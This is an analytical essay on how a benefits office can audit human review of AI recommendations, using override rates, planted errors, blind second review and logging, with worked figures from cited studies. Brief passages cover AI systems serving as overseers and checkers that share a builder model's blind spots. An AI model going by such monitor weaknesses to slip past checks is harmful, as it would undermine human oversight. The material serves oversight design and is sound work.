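Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One compares it with company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo's point is that a clock makes the careless analyst look more productive, so review time has to be read together with the errors that got through. He models the chance of finding an error that is really there as

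$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $V$ is the time spent checking and $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find such an error.

Suppose $\kappa$ is 5 minutes in the benefits office. A reviewer who spends 9 minutes on every claim would catch 83% of the errors. A colleague with the same average, who spends 17 minutes on half her claims and 1 minute on the rest, would catch 97% of the errors in the slow half and 18% in the fast half. If errors are equally common in both halves, she would catch 57% overall. An inspector should therefore ask for the time spent on each claim.

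The model assumes that the reviewer spends her time on a search that can find the error. People often don't.

### Checks that could not have found the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python and gave each six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an obvious fault that failed an automatic check. In the other two, it had a silent defect that passed the check, and participants knew from the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. The researchers logged what participants did on screen, tracked their gaze with smart glasses and measured their heart and breathing with a watch. After each task, participants rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it, both out of 5.

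This let the researchers compare what they call perceived oversight (how well people felt they had checked), behavioural oversight (what people observably did) and effective oversight (whether people fixed the defect).

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. A reviewer's signed statement of confidence in an output may therefore be worth very little. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who rated themselves low. The participants also had no reason to inflate their ratings, whereas reviewers whose manager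 reads the ratings would probably learn to give themselves a 5.

Participants succeeded in only 28 of the 71 cases, although the activity logs showed them going beyond the compulsory check in 65. In 23 cases they did only something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, which left 26 successes. Participants reached the other two successes by other routes.

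In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. A log of program runs would contain one entry for either test.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The share of cases with some additional check stayed at about 91% or 92%, so counting checks would not have shown the improvement.

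A log of opened documents has the same weakness. If it shows that a reviewer never opened the payslips, and she had no other copy, it is strong evidence that she did not compare them with the AI's income figure. If it shows that she opened them, she may still have looked at the name and ignored the amount. Eye tracking would probably not resolve this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' pooled data, gaze seemed to differ between defects that participants fixed and defects they missed, but the differences faded or reversed when each participant was compared with herself. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure either. On this evidence, an office has no good reason to use eye trackers on its reviewers.

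Review time was a better indicator of whether participants noticed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that gap may be time spent fixing the defect after finding it. The pattern also didn't hold between tasks. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, where 1 of 12 fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on one about charges and refunds, where 9 of 12 did. An office that sets a normal review time should therefore set it for a group of similar claims, rather than use the same time for payslips and self-employed accounts.

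Careful work on one case may also be poor evidence of careful work on the next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

These exercises were short and low-stakes, and one participant admitted he would have checked more if the task had been serious, so the 39% should not be applied to benefits reviewers. But their checks seem likely to fail in the same ways, because a reviewer can also easily confirm the wrong thing about a claim.

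### Written reasons

A written reason can contain evidence of human review that the other records lack. A reason such as "Income exceeds the limit" does not provide that evidence, because the reviewer could have copied it from the AI's recommendation or the software could have filled it in. Cigna argues that its letters gave patients the specific reason for each denial, including the coverage policy it applied, but a program that matches codes against policies could supply that reason without a doctor.

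A written reason such as "April to June payslips average £1,910 a month, limit £1,700, refuse" includes a source, a figure and a rule, so a colleague can check the figure against the payslips. If the AI had also displayed that figure, the reviewer might still have copied it, and the reason would then be a false account of what she did. But if the AI's figure was wrong, the colleague would find the error and see that the reviewer had missed it.

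A reviewer's written reason is better evidence of oversight if she writes it before the decision takes effect than if she writes it after a complaint, when she knows what she has to justify. It is also better evidence if she wrote it herself. Some participants in the programming study asked the agent to test its own work, and a benefits reviewer could just as easily ask an AI for three sentences explaining why she agreed with it.

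### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. Managers like it because the software can calculate it without anyone re-examining a claim. But it can mislead them about how reviewers work, because a rate near zero can occur without rubber-stamping and a moderate one without independent judgement.

Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overturns (her catch rate), and $f$ the share of correct ones that she overturns by mistake (her false-alarm rate). Her override rate is

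$$r = eh + (1-e)f$$

Suppose a benefits reviewer handles 1,000 claims over five weeks, and the AI's recommendation is wrong on 50 of them. She catches 30 of the 50 errors and mistakenly overturns 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. The AI's error rate $e$ is then 5%, her catch rate $h$ is 60%, her false override rate $f$ is 2%, and her total override rate is 3% + 1.9% = 4.9%.

Her colleague reads nothing and overturns 49 recommendations at random, so his override rate is also 4.9%. On average, he catches about 2 errors and overturns about 47 correct recommendations.

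| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 1,000 claims | 49 | 49 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | about 2 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 19 | about 47 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 39 | about 94 |

With no review, the office would issue 50 wrong decisions. The careful reviewer reduces that number, and her colleague nearly doubles it. When the only choices are to grant or refuse, overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right, which the override rate doesn't show.

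Changes in the override rate over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose the reviewer's rate falls from 4.9% to 2.6%, or 26 overrides per 1,000 recommendations. The AI may have improved, so that only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and she catches 6 of them and mistakenly overturns 20 others. Or the AI may still get 50 wrong, as before, and she now catches only 7 of them while still overturning 19 correct recommendations.

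A manager who knows the error rate $e$ from a separate audit can use the override rate $r$ to calculate an upper limit on the catch rate. The limit is $r/e$, which a reviewer reaches only if every override is correct. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides 1%, she catches at most 20% of the errors. A low override rate can therefore show that a reviewer misses most errors, but a higher rate doesn't prove that she catches them. Giving reviewers a target for overrides would make the rate even less informative, because the easiest way to meet the target is to override at random.

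### Overrides that leave the answer wrong

The overrides discussed so far were either right or wrong. When the output is a number or a text, a reviewer can also change it and leave it wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list beside the exercise stated which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw one. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

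The suggested mark was always 3 points away from the fair one. The teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, even though the list practically gave them the answer. When the suggested mark was too low, teachers corrected it less well if they believed it came from an AI. Their marks were then off by 1.58 points, compared with 1.38 if they believed it came from a colleague. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under a colleague's mark. When the suggested mark was too high, its supposed source made no statistically detectable difference.

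Averages like these don't show how many teachers changed the mark. If half had left it at 5 and half had corrected it to the fair mark of 8, the average error would be 1.5 points. An override log would show how many changed it, but would count a change from 5 to 6 the same as a change from 5 to 8. It would also count changes that overshot the fair mark. The researchers repeated their analysis without those marks, and the result held.

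Some of the remaining error may be reasonable disagreement, because a teacher might give partial credit for an answer listed as incorrect. The AI label still mattered when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point in either direction. A bigger limitation is that no real student was affected and the survey took about seven minutes. Real marking is also harder, because nobody gives the teacher a list of which answers are correct.

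Because harsh and lenient errors differ, the benefits office has reason to report overrides of refusals separately from overrides of grants. A reviewer who often overturns grants but almost never overturns refusals could have an ordinary overall override rate while letting the AI's harshest mistakes through.

### When a log can support a legal finding

Logging everything may not solve these problems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person could have intervened before an AI agent acted. A log can establish such a finding only if the finding follows from what the log contains. Janssen argues that the log therefore needs a label connecting each event to the legal category, which he calls "typing". It must also record the relation on which the finding depends, such as which event came first or who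 held authority at that moment.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether, before a refusal took effect, someone with authority to overturn it had evidence other than the AI's output in front of them. The log entry is "Claim 4471, document 3 opened 14:02, user 12 approved 14:09." This doesn't settle the question, because document 3 could be a payslip or the AI's own summary, user 12 could be a trainee who needs a manager's permission to overturn anything, and the software could have sent the refusal letter at 14:05, before the approval. Protecting the log against tampering or adding every mouse movement to it would not help. The inspector could answer the question if the log also recorded the document's type, the user's authority and the time the letter was sent.

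In the abstract, the criterion is close to a truism, since no one can answer a question from a record that omits the facts the answer depends on. It is still useful in practice because an office can write down the question before designing the log. The facts don't all have to be in one log. A staff file could prove user 12's authority just as well, provided it shows what that authority was on the day.

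Janssen claims only that these features are necessary; a log can have all of them and still be incomplete or false. He plans to test the idea by giving three panels of experts different versions of the same records, but has not reported any results. The criterion also leaves out questions of evaluation. A log can show whether a reviewer opened the payslips before she decided, but whether her involvement was "meaningful" is partly a judgement that someone has to make from such facts.

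### A minimum record

The record worth keeping for each benefits claim is fairly short.

| What to keep | Who supplies it | What an inspector can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system and version, or a note that none was used | Software | Whether AI was involved in this claim |
| The output as the reviewer first saw it | Software | Which errors came from the AI, and which survived |
| The reviewer's name and her authority that day | Software and staff file | Whether she could overturn the output |
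| When the output appeared, when she decided and when the decision took effect | Software | Whether she acted in time, and whether she had time to check |
| The documents she opened, by type | Software | Whether she had evidence other than the output |
| The fact she checked, the source and what she found | Reviewer | Whether the finding is right, if someone repeats the check |
| The final decision, with a reason for any change | Reviewer | Whether her overrides were improvements |
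| The result of any appeal or audit | Office | Whether the decision was right |

The software can fill in most of this, and the reviewer has to write only the finding and the reason for any change. If that takes 30 seconds per claim, it takes 100 minutes of her 30-hour week, or about 6% of her time. That matters when she has 9 minutes per claim. It would be excessive for checking the spelling of an internal memo, but it seems well worth the time for a decision that could leave someone without an income.

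The office should keep the record for at least as long as the claimant can challenge the decision, which may be much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. It could follow SB 524's rule for the AI's draft and keep it as long as the final document.

The written finding is the most valuable entry because a second person can repeat the check in a minute or two. But when the AI's figure is right, a finding the reviewer copied from the screen looks the same as one she worked out from the payslips.

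## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind second reviews

When the AI's figure is right, a reviewer's written finding is the same whether she checked the figure or copied it. A manager can find out which she does by deliberately giving her a wrong figure and seeing whether she catches it.

Data protection authorities call testing reviewers with planted errors "mystery shopping", after the people shops hire to pose as customers. The consultation version of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests repeatedly giving reviewers misleading data or outputs that they should reject. The authority issued its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance on AI, lists mystery shopping only under "options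 to consider", not among the ways to meet the regulator's expectations.

### How to plant an error

The planted errors should be ones the AI makes in practice. The benefits office can collect them from successful appeals and past audits, such as income counted twice, a child left out of the household, or a loan mistaken for wages. The file needs to contain evidence that would expose each error, because otherwise no reviewer could catch it.

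Some of the planted errors should be omissions, since a reviewer can read a draft closely and still not notice what is missing. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox for physicians, which contained both false statements and harmful omissions. The physicians caught the errors only 25% to 35% of the time, yet 75% of them considered the AI's drafts safe.

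Draft One, Axon's police-report software, can plant errors to test reviewers, but they are far too easy to spot. A department can set it to insert absurd sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive on departments' response to the feature: "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." An officer who deletes the squirrel sentence must have read it, which her signature alone wouldn't prove. But she can delete it without replaying the footage, so the test can't show whether she would notice a remark attributed to the wrong person. Absurd errors are safer to plant than plausible ones, because everyone can recognize them as mistakes if they survive into the final report, whereas a plausible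 falsehood could help convict someone.

The office should tell its reviewers that it plants errors, but not when or where. It should also spread the errors over the working day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. Planting errors only early in the day might therefore overstate how well reviewers perform over the whole day.

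Planting an error in a live claim is risky because the claimant could be wrongly refused if the reviewer misses it. If the AI correctly recommends a grant and the manager changes it to a refusal, the software must hold the decision letter whatever the reviewer decides. The office then restores the original recommendation, and someone reviews the claim properly. A copy of an old claim with new names and dates is safer because it affects nobody, but an experienced reviewer may suspect that it isn't real.

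The reviewer gets credit only if she finds the planted mistake and corrects it. Replacing one wrong income figure with another doesn't count, and neither does overturning the refusal for an unrelated reason. Soon afterwards, the manager should tell her the result and show her the document that exposed the error, because in ordinary work she might never learn that she had missed a similar error.

### What airports have learned

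Airports have tested their screeners this way for years. Because a screener may never see a real bomb, many airports use threat image projection, software that superimposes a stored X-ray image of a weapon on the image of a passenger's bag, usually for between 1% and 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether it had projected a threat. If it had, she examines the bag again without the fake image. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales quote a remark from 1964 about its use with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

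Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To validate the screeners' scores, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores also did better in the covert tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half.

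But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected threats. This evidence suggests that planted errors are a reasonable way to rank reviewers but a poor way to estimate how many real errors they catch.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the benefits office plants four errors a week among one reviewer's 200 claims. That is 2% of her work, within the airports' range, and reviewing those claims takes her 36 minutes at 9 minutes each. After five weeks she has caught 12 of the 20 planted errors, or 60%.

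Chance can strongly affect a score based on only 20 planted errors. The exact 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so she could be missing anywhere from 19% to 64% of errors. If all five reviewers together catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%, but this is the rate for the whole office, so the manager can't use it to identify who needs help. A difference between two reviewers, such as 16 catches and 12 out of 20, could also be due to chance. Two reviewers who both have a true catch rate of 70% would finish at least four catches apart more than one time in five.

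A run with no misses is easier to interpret. If a reviewer's true catch rate is $p$, the chance that she catches $n$ planted errors in a row is $p^n$. The run supports a catch rate above $p$, at the usual 95% confidence, once $p^n$ falls below 5%. Supporting a rate above 80% takes 14 catches in a row, since $0.8^{14}$ is 4.4%, and supporting a rate above 90% takes 29. If she misses one error, she needs 21 catches out of 22 to support a rate above 80%.

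Telling reviewers apart takes many more tests. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of the airport scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 projected threats per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and that took 214. At four planted errors a week, the benefits office would need about a year to reach 214. It could need more or fewer tests, depending on how much its reviewers differ and how hard the errors are.

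### Good judgement and readiness to object

Judging reviewers by catch rate alone rewards suspicion, because a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would catch every planted error. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, or how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, from the criterion, or how much evidence she needs before she objects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI models as overseers, explains that accuracy can change because the overseer has become better at telling right from wrong outputs or because it has become more suspicious, and that the two call for opposite changes in design.

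Let $h$ and $f$ again be the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(h) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 2% becomes −2.05. The careful reviewer from the override example catches 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct recommendations, so her $d'$ is 0.25 + 2.05, or 2.3. Her colleague who overturns 4.9% of all recommendations at random has a $d'$ of 0. The middle column below shows the careful reviewer's results if she kept the same sensitivity but objected more readily.

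| Per 1,000 claims, 50 of them with a wrong recommendation | Careful reviewer | Same reviewer, quicker to object | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 40 | about 2 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 19 | 68 | about 47 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 39 | 78 | about 94 |

When the reviewer raised her catch rate from 60% to 80%, the number of wrong decisions doubled, so a manager who praised her for the higher catch rate would be rewarding worse results. The office would do better with no review at all, which would leave 50 wrong decisions.

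That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, the careful reviewer's mistakes add up to 20 × 5 + 19 = 119 units of harm, and the more suspicious version's to 10 × 5 + 68 = 118, so there is almost nothing between them. The best threshold for objecting is

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-e}{e} \cdot \frac{K_f}{K_m}$$

where $e$ is again the AI's error rate, $K_f$ is the cost of overturning a correct recommendation rather than accepting it, and $K_m$ is the cost of missing an error rather than catching it. With 5% of recommendations wrong and equal costs, $\beta^*$ is 19. The reviewer should then object only if what she sees in the file is at least 19 times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If a missed error is five times as bad, the threshold drops to 3.8. The office has to settle how bad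 each mistake is before it sets anyone a target.

Changing the software can also shift reviewers' criterion, meaning how much evidence they require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that evaluations of AI assistance usually report accuracy and agreement with the AI, neither of which shows whether a design has shifted the criterion. Reviewers could be equally accurate with two different screens even if one led them to miss errors and the other led them to reject good advice.

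Calculating $f$ requires either re-examining a sample of overrides or including test claims whose recommendations the office has already confirmed are correct. Airports often lack this information. The system that Buser and colleagues studied supplied only a total count of rejected bags, and many of those bags did break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. When there are few planted errors, a reviewer may also catch them all, which makes $d'$ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of planted errors, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

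### Estimating the errors that escaped

Planted errors also let the office estimate how many natural errors reviewers missed. Over the same five weeks, the careful reviewer corrected 30 natural errors in her 1,000 ordinary claims. If she catches natural errors at the same 60% rate as planted ones, there were about 30/0.6 = 50, and she missed about 20.

The 30 must include only overrides that someone has confirmed were right. A manager who used all 49 of her overrides would conclude that the AI had made 82 errors. The number of escaped errors is also uncertain because the catch rate is uncertain. If the true rate is 81%, only 7 errors escaped, and if it is 36%, 53 did. If she had caught 60 of 100 planted errors instead of 12 of 20, the range would be 13 to 30 escaped errors, which is narrow enough to be useful.

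### Four ways the test can mislead

The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to catch, but the airport results give good reason to doubt that. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% of them artificial-looking or unrealistic. One unrealistic scenario they described was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on projected images and still miss a real weapon.

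An office can reduce this problem by submitting fictional claims that it already knows the AI gets wrong. The claimant is invented, but the AI makes the error itself, much as the airport's auditors carried real objects. The office can also measure the gap between a reviewer's miss rates on natural and planted errors. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and check software, divides a checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If a reviewer missed 8 of 20 planted errors (40%) and a separate audit finds that she missed 28 of 50 natural ones (56%), the ratio is 1.4. The next time she corrects 30 natural errors, the office should assume that there were about 68 and that she missed about 38. Ghanem treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker shares the builder's blind spots, but in a benefits office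 it could mean that the planted errors are too easy.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute it to a change in how readily people respond, which in the terms used above is mainly a shift in the criterion. Airports project fake threats partly to counteract this effect. The test therefore improves the performance it measures, and the catch rate may fall once the test stops.

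In the benefits office the effect should be modest, because four planted errors a week raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 7%. But if the AI were wrong once in 1,000 claims, a reviewer would see 20 planted errors for every natural one. The remedy is to plant errors at a steady, low rate, because a week of intensive testing is weak evidence of how reviewers perform during the rest of the year. In the physicians' inbox, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, so the physicians' catch rate in ordinary work could be even lower.

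Reviewers' beliefs about the AI may matter as much as its error rate. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may react less sharply, but an office that tells reviewers its AI is accurate should probably expect them to check less.

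Staff can also learn the test. At the airport, the average score on projected threats rose over the four years to 90%. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. Each image library held about 1,000 images, with every object shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. As more screeners approached a perfect score, their scores also became less reliable for distinguishing between them. The number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

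Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. The benefits office is much smaller and its reviewers talk to each other, so it should use each planted error only briefly. It can also mix planted claims with ordinary ones and ask two experienced reviewers to guess which are planted. If they do better than chance, some detail is revealing the planted claims, perhaps a claim number out of sequence or a date that falls on a Sunday.

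Finally, monitoring can make people afraid to disagree with the AI. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns of this "chilling effect" and cites employment offices in Poland, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. Planted errors could have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who worries about missing one can protect herself by objecting to everything, like the more suspicious reviewer in the table.

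Either way, the manager should explain the scheme in advance, report mistaken overrides alongside missed errors, and treat a missed error as a reason for training. The Dutch authority says reviewers should be free to overrule the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but the organisation must still be able to judge the quality of their work. Airports are stricter. EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to take further training, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. If a benefits office did the same with only 20 planted errors per person, it would often punish reviewers for bad luck.

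### Blind second review

A manager who doesn't want to deceive the staff by planting errors can look for natural ones. A second reviewer takes a random sample of closed claims and decides each one from the documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person works out who was right. The office looks up the AI's recommendation only after this, and checks whether the first reviewer caught any mistake in it. Hiding the AI's answer is essential because, as Ghanem points out, people who read it before forming a view no longer make their mistakes independently of the AI.

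Blind second review needs no planted errors, and it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But it is slow. To find 20 natural errors when 5% of recommendations are wrong, the second reviewer must check about 400 recommendations, which takes 60 hours at 9 minutes each. Reviewing 20 planted errors takes 3 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

A blind review is more efficient at measuring how many final decisions are wrong, because every claim in the sample counts. Showing that the error rate is very low still takes a large sample. By the reasoning Lijo applies to AI drafts, the office would need 299 correct decisions in a row to support the conclusion that fewer than 1% are wrong.

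The second reviewer also misses errors, and tends to miss the same ones as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors overall, but 10% of an easy half and 70% of a hard half. If their misses were unrelated, both would overlook 16% of the errors, or 8 out of 50. With this split, both overlook 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of the total, or about 12 out of 50.

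The overlap also makes the first reviewer look better than she is. The second reviewer finds 30 of the 50 errors, mostly easy ones, and the first caught about 22 of those. The office would estimate her catch rate at 75% when it is really 60%.

The second reviewer should therefore have more time and, if possible, different evidence, such as payroll records from the tax authority. A second AI system could do some of this work cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first even if it comes from a different supplier. Ghanem argues that models from separate companies can share blind spots because they learned from much of the same public data.

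### Cases decided without the AI

The Dutch Data Protection Authority also suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. The benefits office could hide the recommendation on a random 5% of claims, or on ten per reviewer each week. If a second reviewer establishes the right answers, the manager can see how well people decide unaided and whether their skills are fading in the way Bainbridge described.

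For systems that only select people for investigation, the authority proposes adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. A fraud investigator who sees only flagged claims may come to treat every claim as suspicious. Mixing in unflagged claims gives her a reason not to, and may also reveal fraud that the algorithm missed.

An office could even make every decision this way. In the arrangement that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

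$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. If the AI is right on 95% of claims and people are right on 90%, then 98.1% of final decisions are right. Per 1,000 claims, the office would issue 19 wrong decisions instead of the AI's 50, and a second person would have to review 140 claims.

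The real result would be worse if reviewers shared the AI's blind spots or were weak themselves. If reviewers are right on only 70% of claims without help, the arrangement gives 111 wrong decisions per 1,000, more than twice as many as the AI alone. Even if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, reviewers have to be right on at least 81% of claims for the arrangement to beat an AI that is right on 95%. The office can check whether its reviewers reach that level by having them decide a sample of claims before they see the AI's recommendation.

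## How to show that a decision did not rest on an AI output

A rule that forbids a reviewer to rely on an AI limits how far its output may influence her, even when the output is right. She can therefore break the rule even if she catches every planted error. The evidence she needs to show compliance depends on how much influence the rule allows.

### Three rules against reliance

Under a sole-basis rule, an AI output may not be the only ground for a decision. Some US police departments have such a rule for facial recognition, and Article 22 of the GDPR is similar. Under a decisive-basis rule, the reviewer must reach the same decision she would have reached without the output. A no-use rule forbids her to consult the AI at all, even if doing so would not change her decision. The CJEU's test in the SCHUFA ruling, whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score, probably falls between a sole-basis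 and a decisive-basis rule.

| Rule | What it forbids in the benefits office | What would show that the reviewer kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Sole basis | Refusing a claim only because the AI recommends it | She considered the payslips, and different payslips could have changed her decision |
| Decisive basis | Refusing a claim that she would have granted without the recommendation | She would have refused it anyway |
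| No use | Consulting the AI about the claim | No AI output about the claim reached her before she decided |

If a reviewer would have refused a claim whatever the payslips in the file showed, the payslips played no part in her decision, and the AI recommendation was her only ground for it. Her decision would still pass if the office read a sole-basis rule as requiring only that the file contain some other evidence, which an inspector can check in a minute.

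### Why one case record cannot settle the matter

Suppose two reviewers handle identical claims and leave identical records.

| | What the record shows | What she would have done if the AI had recommended a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | AI output: refuse. Document: payslips. Finding: income £1,910, limit £1,700. Decision: refuse | Add up the payslips and refuse |
| Reviewer B | AI output: refuse. Document: payslips. Finding: income £1,910, limit £1,700. Decision: refuse | Glance at the payslips and grant |

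Both reviewers correctly validated the output, but Reviewer B relied on it, because she adds up payslips only when the AI recommends a refusal. The reviewers differ only in the last column, which describes something that never happened, so even a very detailed log of these two claims could not contain it. Asking them may not help either, since Reviewer B could believe that she always adds up the payslips.

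Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to define secrecy. Under a policy called noninterference, commands from users with high security clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) point out that a single run of a system cannot be judged by this policy in isolation, because whether the policy allows the run depends on whether it also allows the same run with the high-clearance commands deleted. They call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty, to distinguish it from a trace property, which each run meets or fails on its own.

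With the AI output in place of the secret commands, and the decision in place of what the other users observe, noninterference becomes a ban on reliance. Let $D(x, y)$ be the decision a reviewer reaches when the evidence is $x$ and the AI output is $y$. She does not rely on the output if

$$D(x, y) = D(x, y') \quad \text{for every other output } y', \text{ including none}$$

A case record contains only one value of $D$, but testing the condition requires comparing at least two. The stricter reading of a sole-basis rule raises the same problem, because it depends on whether $D$ would have changed if $x$ had been different.

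A rule against opening the AI's recommendation is easier to apply to a single case than a rule against relying on it. One of Clarkson and Schneider's trace properties is a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, and a ban on deciding a claim after opening the AI's recommendation has the same form. A single log entry can prove a breach. An office that wants to prevent reliance may therefore find it simpler to prevent access, if it can do without the AI's help on those claims. Proving that a reviewer kept the rule is harder, because the log would have to cover every way an output could have reached her.

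### Five kinds of evidence

The best evidence that a decision did not rest on an AI output is that the reviewer never saw the output. But a reviewer can receive an output without being told that it came from AI. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail after facial-recognition software wrongly linked her to bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator told police in one county that the software had identified her. The investigator wrote to police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives in those two counties could have relied on the software without knowing that anyone had used it.

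A judgement that the reviewer recorded before the software showed her the output is almost as good. If she entered "refuse", saw that the AI agreed, and then refused the claim, she would have made the same decision with no output. She might have given way if the AI had recommended granting the claim, but for most decisive-basis rules the comparison with no output is probably the one that matters. If she changes her answer after seeing the output, the record is evidence that her decision rested on it, and over many claims these changes give the reliance level that Guo and colleagues define. This method works whether or not judging first makes reviewers more accurate. However, a reviewer who knows the AI's answer is coming may enter the first thing that occurs to her.

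Dated, independent evidence shows that the decision could have been justified without the AI output, but not that the same decision would have been made. US courts apply a similar test to search warrants. Writing for an Ohio appeal court in *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) explains that if police knowingly or recklessly put a falsehood in a warrant application, the court sets it aside and decides whether the rest still justifies the search. This test establishes whether the remaining evidence was sufficient, but not what the police would have done with it. The date matters because evidence gathered before the output cannot have been shaped by it, while someone who starts looking afterwards may look only for confirmation.

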